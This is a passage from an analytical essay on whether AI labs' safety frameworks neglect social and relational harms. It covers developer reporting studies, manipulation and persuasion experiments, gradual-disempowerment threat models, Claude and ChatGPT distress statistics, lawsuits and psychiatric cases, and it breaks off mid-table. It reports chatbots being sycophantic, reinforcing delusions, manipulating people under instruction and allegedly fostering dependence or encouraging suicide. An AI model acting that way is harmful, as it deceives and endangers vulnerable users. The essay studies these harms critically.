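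Fearnley and colleagues argue that chatbots now pose risks of psychological harm similar to those of social media. Studies have linked social media to symptoms of depression, addiction and disordered eating, especially among young people, and lawmakers responded by widening their idea of online safety. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". As one example of the risk from chatbots, Fearnley and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which gave ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI prompts containing terms such as "thinspiration". The responses to 23% of the prompts promoted eating disorders.

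A second, practical reason is that psychologists already have ways to measure distress, and safety engineers could use them within their existing methods. Fearnley and colleagues illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram. The engineer puts an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. One cause might be poor monitoring by the developer, and the consequences range from brief upset to serious psychological harm. The engineer then adds controls on both sides. More adversarial testing may prevent the event, and limiting how much someone can use the chatbot may reduce the damage afterwards. Unlike OpenAI's biological threat model, this method doesn't require a malicious user, so it suits relational harm fairly well.

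Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms for two reasons. First, such harms are indirect, develop over a long time and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers can't identify and estimate them from a model's outputs. Second, including them would broaden safety to cover nearly everything people value. To illustrate, they quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harms to AI ethics, which they think includes safety.

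Defenders of the frameworks might like this reasoning because it accepts that a safety process needs limits, though it sets them differently. Serious distress in one user counts even if nobody dies, and a company must decide how much risk of it is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues deliberately set a low bar for psychological harm, one that includes passing frustration, and rely on the risk assessment to separate trivial cases from serious ones.

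The line they draw has problems in practice because they define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and a dependent user may feel neither. The divorced man who stopped ringing his friends may be quite content, at least for a while, so a company that looked only for distress would overlook his dependence.

Testability doesn't clearly separate psychological from systemic harms either. Discrimination is one of the systemic harms that Fearnley and colleagues would exclude, yet a developer can measure bias in hiring scores before release. A psychological harm such as a user's dependence over many months is harder to test. If the aim is to include whatever a company can test, it makes more sense to ask, as Solaiman and colleagues do, which part of each harm shows up in the model. The safety process would then cover bias in the scores but not the long-term effect on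 the labour market.

### What developers report

The most extensive evidence on how developers evaluate social harm comes from Reuel and colleagues. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, such as technical reports and system cards, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 were developers' publications that compared their own models with others. The searches ran from July to October 2025, so they missed everything companies published about their 2026 models.

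The researchers looked for seven kinds of base-level evaluation, adapted from the taxonomy of Solaiman and colleagues: bias and representational harm, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. For bias, a report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for it, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. They modified the criteria for environmental impact and financial cost, which depend more on facts about hardware and resources than on test scores.

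First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64, so a typical developer gave less than a vague mention while a typical outside evaluator gave nearly full detail. The difference held in every category. In a statistical model that accounted for the provider and its location, first-party reports had roughly 9 to 106 times lower odds of a higher score than third-party ones, depending on the category, although the estimate for labour conditions is unreliable because there was so little data. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned labour conditions.

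The two averages exaggerate the gap somewhat. Reuel and colleagues searched for release reports whether or not they discussed social impact, so many of them scored zero. They found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of topics such as bias, so papers that evaluated no such topic would not have turned up. The low first-party average is still informative. Weighting the study's quarterly figures by the number of models gives an even lower average for release reports alone, about 0.56.

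The same quarterly figures give a rough picture of how reporting changed:

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

New developers who never reported much could explain part of this decline, but Reuel and colleagues found that reporting also became thinner across successive models from the same company. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague mentions for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. Bias reporting recovered in the last quarter the study covered, rising from 0.32 to 1.09, but only eleven models came out in that quarter. Environmental reporting did not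 recover.

Thin reporting on social impact doesn't go together with weak frameworks. Five developers appear both in the provider averages that Reuel and colleagues published and in the framework grades that Stelling and colleagues gave for SaferAI:

| Developer | Framework grade (Stelling and colleagues) | Social impact reporting, 0–3 (Reuel and colleagues) | Bias reporting, 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
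| Anthropic | 34% | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Google (framework grade for Google DeepMind) | 20% | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Cohere | 8% | 1.00 | 1.83 |

The two companies with the best frameworks have the lowest scores for social impact. This suggests that an outsider can't learn much about how openly a company reports on bias or privacy from its detailed policy on catastrophic risk. Critics could argue that companies strengthen one kind of testing at the expense of the other, but the comparison can't establish this because it covers only five companies and its averages mix models from different years. Meta's overall score also depends heavily on its environmental reporting, which averaged 2.75.

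Reuel and colleagues scored what developers reported, not how good their tests were. A company that tested carefully for bias and published nothing would score 0, while one that ran a misleading benchmark and described it fully would score 3. They also didn't score reports on biological weapons or cyberattack on the same scale, and they left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR because those dealt with other risks. The study therefore shows that reporting on social impact is thin, but not how much thinner it is than reporting on catastrophic risk. There are only cruder signs of that difference, such as how much longer Google's safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon is than its model card.

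None of the seven categories covers relational harm, so even an excellent OpenAI study of emotional reliance would not raise the company's score. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects that depend on how people use a deployed system, because developers often can't assess them without knowing the application. The findings directly support the argument that bias and privacy are under-evaluated, but they support it only by analogy for dependence and delusion.

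### What developers say about their priorities

To find out why reporting was so thin, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing models at for-profit and non-profit developers. Several described choices rather than technical obstacles. One interviewee said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but didn't treat it as a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same interviewee said evaluations tend to happen if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment a touchy subject and thought companies stayed silent because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

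Sensitive content fits this explanation. Developers and third parties reported on it more consistently than on any other category, and the same interviewee said that OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate it very intensively. A chatbot's racist insult can embarrass a company within hours because anyone can post a screenshot. There is no such screenshot when a chatbot ranks some applicants slightly lower or when a user comes to rely on it emotionally.

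Some of the gaps also exist because social impacts are hard to evaluate. Interviewees complained that most categories lack good tests and that new ones take a long time to design. One said there were no evaluations for bias because it depends so heavily on context. Sensitive content is easier to define, at least within one culture. Reuel and colleagues accept difficulty as an explanation for privacy and labour conditions, but not for environmental impact, because developers used to report it and then stopped. A company that measured the energy used to train a model in 2022 could presumably still do so in 2025.

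Ten interviews are a small sample, and by the study's own account it reached few people outside Europe and North America. Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker, but it prevents anyone from checking their accounts against what their employers did. Their explanations are nevertheless consistent with the scores. Developers report most on the category where neglect could damage their reputation, and least on labour conditions, where disclosure would attract few customers.

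### Staff, money and authority

Reporting is a poor measure of the resources devoted to evaluating each harm. Public evidence about those resources is fragmentary and mostly about OpenAI, and much of it comes from leaks.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. According to IBTimes Australia's account of the investigation, OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate several possible replies from one to seven. OpenAI wants them to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, a trait closely connected to relational harm, but also to make the chatbot use fewer emojis and sound more professional.

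OpenAI therefore puts considerable work into sycophancy, which counts against the idea that companies ignore such harms. But the contractors are improving a product. Their ratings help the company choose the best of several replies, and the best one can still reinforce a delusion. A safety evaluation would need to estimate how often replies reinforce delusions and set a rate at which the company delays the release.

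The project also shows that OpenAI has some of the data that tests for relational harm would need. Along with each conversation, the contractors see a summary of the user's earlier interactions with ChatGPT, so they know something about the person over time. But this evidence is in private conversations, which creates a difficulty for those who want more evaluation of deployed products. OpenAI filters out names and addresses but admits that the filter can miss personal details, and the contractors read some chats that users had asked ChatGPT to keep confidential.

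Another group of employees looks for users who may be dangerous, and their experience shows how much authority matters. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, but its investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for users' privacy and raised the reasonable concern that an unannounced police visit can badly distress a young person and their family. In one case, staff wanted to alert the authorities about a user who had described gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's leaders decided not to. Months later, in February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised, and the company says it would now refer the account to the police.

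OpenAI has since begun referring far more cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's statement that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. The earlier rate works out at roughly four to eight a quarter, so referrals rose at least 25-fold. OpenAI gave no breakdown, and the rise may partly reflect more users or better detection. But investigators had already been asking to refer more cases, so OpenAI's policy was at least part of the reason the earlier number was low.

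Violence towards others is a different problem from emotional reliance, and referring a case after the fact is different from evaluating a model before release. None of these reports gives the number of OpenAI employees who test for dependence or delusion, the number who test for biological weapons, or the cost of either group. They also don't show how the company divides its safety research between questions it can answer before release and questions about products already in use. The claim that companies spend too little on present harms therefore rests mainly on indirect evidence: thin reports, developers' own descriptions of their priorities, and the weaker powers of the teams that work on these harms.

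### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms that AI already causes. Researchers can test the effect on public attention by showing people news about AI catastrophe and then asking how worried they are about bias or privacy. The results wouldn't settle whether companies divert resources, because a reader can worry about two dangers at once, while a company has to choose which one a researcher works on in a given month.

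The interviews by Reuel and colleagues give only weak support to the claim that testing for catastrophic risks took resources from evaluating social harms. The developers they quote blamed politics, reputation, missing methods and, in one case, a lack of research staff. They didn't complain that biological or cyber testing had taken their resources. The timing doesn't fit very well either. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.73 in the second quarter of 2023, before the first framework took effect in September 2023. Bias reporting weakened later, in the second half of 2024, after several companies had published frameworks, so competition for resources could have contributed to that decline.

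Tests for catastrophic and relational harms also probably compete more for some resources than for others. A virologist who designs biological tests could not easily switch to studying loneliness, so cutting the biological team wouldn't produce a team for relational harm. But both kinds of testing need computing power, access to the model in the last weeks before launch, and attention from the executives who approve the release. If a company has two weeks for all its final tests, it will probably give most of that time to the ones that can stop the launch.

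## The case that social harms can themselves become catastrophic

A third position in the debate over narrow frameworks is that social harms can lead to catastrophe, whereas arguments on both sides usually treat the two as separate problems. On this view, manipulation, lost privacy, unemployment and dependence on AI could gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock, or until its people have little influence over it. If so, a framework that leaves out social harms also leaves out one route to the catastrophes it exists to prevent.

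Supporters of the third position think that social harms make one another worse, so a company that assessed each harm separately would miss much of the danger. This claim is stronger than the argument that a mild harm can rival a disaster if it reaches enough people.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) causes the catastrophe abruptly, for example by using up the world's resources in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission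 does much damage.

On the accumulative path, different AI systems first cause local problems, which spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military. The problems then make one another worse. For instance, if faked videos have made people distrust the news, a government will find it harder to calm a financial panic. Each disruption also reduces society's ability to correct itself, so the next one does more damage.

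Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI assistants manipulate opinion, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and a distrustful public riots. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

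Social harms that kill nobody could still raise the risk of catastrophe by making a society less able to recover from crises. Suppose a society has a 10% chance each year of a severe crisis and fails to recover from one crisis in 1,000. Its yearly chance of permanent collapse is 1 in 10,000. If distrust and unemployment raise the failure rate to one crisis in 100, the chance of collapse rises to 1 in 1,000, even though crises are no more common.

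These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. This gap is the weakest part of the argument. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model how the harms interact and test the models against historical data. She also leaves open how much disruption a society could absorb.

A defender of existing frameworks could also object that they already cover large cyberattacks, the trigger in her scenario, so preventing the attack would prevent the collapse. The best reply is that no framework will stop every shock, and some shocks, such as a natural pandemic, have nothing to do with AI.

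It is also hard to show that a collapse would be permanent, since humanity has survived the fall of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is weaker evidence for permanent damage than for damage that spreads quickly.

### Gradual disempowerment

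*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers. This catastrophe could happen without a final shock or an AI system seizing power.

The first premise is that the economy, culture and states serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack an outside reference point for measuring how well these systems serve people, which would make it hard to tell a decline caused by AI from the usual failings of markets and governments.

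They then argue that people keep these systems serving their interests through deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company, and because the systems depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so well-established institutions can apparently survive when the state depends less on taxpayers.

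In the third step, people lose influence because AI replaces their labour and judgement. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. This assumes that AI can do most work better or more cheaply than people, and that people won't use their votes and property to secure their position while they still have bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably for a time on investments or state payments, but think their influence would shrink anyway.

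The fourth step is that AI systems will be better at pursuing rewards that already encourage harm. An app that earns money from attention could use AI to work out what keeps each user from logging off. But regulators could use AI too, for example to detect illegal discrimination, and it isn't clear which side would gain more.

Next, failures in one system spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they become dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. However, many governments eventually restricted the tobacco industry and smoking declined, so corrections can spread between systems too.

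In the last step of the argument, people lose so much influence that they can't command resources or even meet their basic needs, and they can't regain that influence. This is the argument's largest leap, because the loss has to be worldwide and permanent. A large country that kept people in charge could prevent that, unless competition forced it to follow the rest.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, and many historical trends have reversed. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance but expect competition to defeat it and AI-equipped police to suppress it. Still, they don't show that it would fail. Resistance may not make the transition safe, however. Jedlička thinks the expectation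 of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues treat relational harm as part of AI's effect on culture. They note that few people have access to limitless affection and patience from others, while AI companions can supply both cheaply. Companions might therefore take over many of the roles of friends, partners and therapists, which would give AI systems more influence over what people believe and value. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how common and how deep these relationships become, and testing how well models can influence people emotionally.

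Even if social harms can become catastrophic, testing a single model may be the wrong way to evaluate that risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event, so much of the work of managing it would happen later, as society adopts AI. If the danger comes from the combined effect of thousands of products, testing any one model will not reveal it, and one company delaying its release will do little to reduce it.

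Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would continue. She also wants researchers to give equal attention to how social risks compound. The possibility that they do is a good reason to study social harms more closely, but it doesn't settle which of them should be grounds for stopping a release.

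### Manipulation in and out of the frameworks

Manipulation is a useful test of the third position because companies disagree about whether to treat it as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy, but the April 2025 version removed persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions.

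Another objection to the argument about society-wide solutions, besides those from thezvi and from Stelling and colleagues, is that it applies equally to biological weapons. Protection against them depends on public health services and controls on laboratory supplies, yet OpenAI still tests its models for biological capability.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added its threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings in September 2025. OpenAI has since begun to cover manipulation again, but only in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets no tiers for it.

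*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) explains how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro. The paper distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can judge for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through guilt or false urgency.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some then chatted with one of two versions of a model, both versions having a hidden goal of changing or strengthening their view. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group read one-sided information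 cards instead. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, which the researchers explained at the end.

The results varied by subject. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, and telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference. Both versions also outperformed the cards in finance. The model was least effective in health, where the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that results from one country apply in another.

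Akbulut and colleagues also used another AI model to identify and count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. Using more tactics was not reliably associated with more influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, although the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

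A company therefore needs to measure both how often a model manipulates and how much it changes people. The second measure is weak in these studies because participants who changed their minds may have responded to a good argument. The studies also left out companionship, romance and mental health, the settings closest to relational harm.

### How persuasive current models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether persuasion is a new danger. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, first released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

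In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

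| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and could see what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

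The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it, which supports testing by developers.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

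Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

These results make it harder to exclude persuasion under OpenAI's criteria on the grounds that it is unmeasurable or not new. They don't show that it is severe. Changes of opinion that mostly fade are less alarming than permanent ones, but a change that lasted a few weeks could still decide a close election if it happened shortly before the vote. The follow-up came too late to show how much of the effect remained after a few weeks.

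The accumulative argument needs evidence about people who talk to persuasive systems repeatedly for years, but these participants were paid strangers in short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in ordinary use. The work comes from Anthropic and academic collaborators, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' chats without permission.

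The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A chat transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They also recorded signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

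| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development. Sycophancy was the usual cause of distorted beliefs. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built further beliefs on its answer. Emotional attachment and dependence were both associated with higher rates of disempowerment, though neither counted as disempowerment in itself.

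Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than average. The same was true of conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore mistake some of this harm for success.

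Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potential disempowerment became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

The rates are rough. The classifier was usually within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" case might be a moderate one. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier labelled one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers saw only single conversations and would have missed a user who acted on Claude's advice and never mentioned it again.

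Sharma and colleagues suggest how these individual harms could contribute to gradual disempowerment. People who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, and if they also let it make their judgements, more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody really holds. The researchers' data support only one part of this argument, that some users let AI make judgements they might later wish they had made themselves. It is unknown whether enough people do this to change a society.

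### Why dependence needs a different kind of threshold

Manipulation fits a capability threshold fairly well because someone can deliberately use it on a target. Evaluators can instruct a model to change people's minds, measure how well it succeeds, and estimate what a fraudster or a political campaign could do with that ability. Dependence fits less well because it often arises without anyone intending it, as when the divorced man's chatbot separated him from his friends though nobody had told it to.

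Testing the limits of a model's capabilities would reveal little about this risk. Almost any fluent chatbot could encourage attachment if told to play a devoted partner, so nearly every model would cross the threshold. Two equally capable models might also treat the man differently, with one suggesting that he call a friend and the other asking him to stay and talk. That difference comes from how the models tend to behave, which depends heavily on training.

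The user ratings show how a company could accidentally train a chatbot to agree with people more, by training it on ratings that favor agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of such answers. Ordinary training of this kind might not cause disempowering answers, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

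Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already cover misalignment, which partly concerns what a model tends to do without instructions. Companies therefore can't exclude dependence just because it also concerns a model's habits. A threshold for dependence could limit how often a model discourages human contact in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues measured a tendency of this kind, though not dependence, when they found an 8.8% rate of manipulative tactics without instructions to manipulate.

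The accumulative argument gives companies a reason to look for such habits early, since a small tendency could affect millions of people before anyone noticed a change in society. But it is a weak basis for deciding whether to test at all. Companies that had to show dependence could lead to catastrophe before evaluating it might wait decades for the evidence, and the harm to individual users is reason enough to start sooner.

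## How much harm emotional and social use of AI is causing

Defenders and critics of the narrow frameworks disagree about how many people come to harm when they use AI for emotional and social purposes, and how much of that harm the AI causes. Harm to a few dozen people who were already ill would justify much less testing than harm to a million people who would otherwise have been well. Company statistics show how many users seem to be in distress. Lawsuits and medical cases describe how a chatbot may have made things worse for a particular person, but only experiments can show fairly directly whether chatbots do so on average.

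### What OpenAI's figures count

The most widely quoted numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems in a given week. Earlier that month, Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used his figure to convert the psychosis estimate into a number of people, and the table does the same for all three problems.

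| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because a user can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people twice. The figures also cover only one week. Over a year, the total showing signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 if they were the same people every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. The true number lies somewhere between the two, but a weekly estimate isn't enough to narrow it down.

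OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as medical tests for rare diseases do. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add about 400,000 people to each row, or most of the psychosis estimate and a third of each of the others. The system also misses some people, so the true figures could be higher.

Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 229 million people worldwide had depression in 2021, or about 3% of humanity. If ChatGPT's users are depressed at the same rate, about 24 million of them are depressed for reasons unrelated to AI. Some people also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. OpenAI would count a suicidal user the same way whether ChatGPT had made him worse, had no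 effect on him or persuaded him to call a friend.

The attachment estimate comes closer to measuring a harm from AI, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's definition includes exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. But a user may have lost those relationships before the attachment formed, and it is hard to tell from the user's messages which came first.

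Sharma and colleagues counted conversations with Claude, while OpenAI counted ChatGPT users, so comparing their rates can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT.

### What lawsuits allege

Several families blame ChatGPT for a death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes the suit that Matt and Maria Raine filed in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. The Raines say his chat logs show ChatGPT validating his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that if anything caused the harm, it was Adam's misuse of the product.

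The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man, alleges something closer to relational harm in her lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, she claims that ChatGPT went from a useful resource to a confidant, then to an unlicensed therapist, and finally encouraged him to die. She accuses OpenAI of designing the product to foster "unhealthy dependencies". OpenAI called the death tragic and said it was reviewing the filings.

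Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a delusion by telling him that he was not crazy and that his mother was spying on him. The complaint also says he had struggled with alcohol after a divorce in 2018, so ChatGPT was not the only possible influence on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in April 2026. The ruling dealt with whether the suit could continue alongside one that Soelberg's mother's estate had brought in a state court, not whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

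Prior mental illness is a less obvious explanation for the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account that he had no history of mental health problems and for almost three years had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for tasks such as homework and finding hiking routes. They allege that over the next three months it led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, and that it alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life. According to the family, police investigators named these long philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. A police finding would be stronger evidence than a complaint, but this account of it comes from one side in a lawsuit.

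The total number of lawsuits is a poor measure of relational harm because some concern other kinds of harm. For example, one man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence.

Lawsuits can bring out evidence that isn't available elsewhere, especially the full record of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. But they can't show how common the harm is, even if the plaintiffs win. If a chatbot contributed to 20 suicides and prevented 40, there might be 20 lawsuits but no court record of the 40 people it helped.

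### What doctors have seen

Psychiatrists have begun to describe patients whose delusions grew while they were using a chatbot, which the press calls "AI psychosis". The term is not an established diagnosis. The individual reports are detailed, but the patients usually had other risk factors too:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, the diagnosis was a psychosis brought on by a substance.
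- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for a first psychotic episode. He improved little in six weeks and came to spend most evenings alone with an AI system.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, presents a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors looked extensively for a physical illness.

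Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that would fit such cases. A vulnerable person spends long periods talking to a chatbot that tends to agree and sometimes invents facts, and each answer gives the person more material for a delusion. The proposal is plausible, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use these systems, concludes that the case evidence can suggest such mechanisms but does not establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

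A larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how often doctors record the problem. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for people with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read those notes to see what part AI had played. Chatbot use had apparently made psychosis worse in 28 patients, or 0.013% of those whose notes were searched.

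| How the chatbot was involved | Patients |
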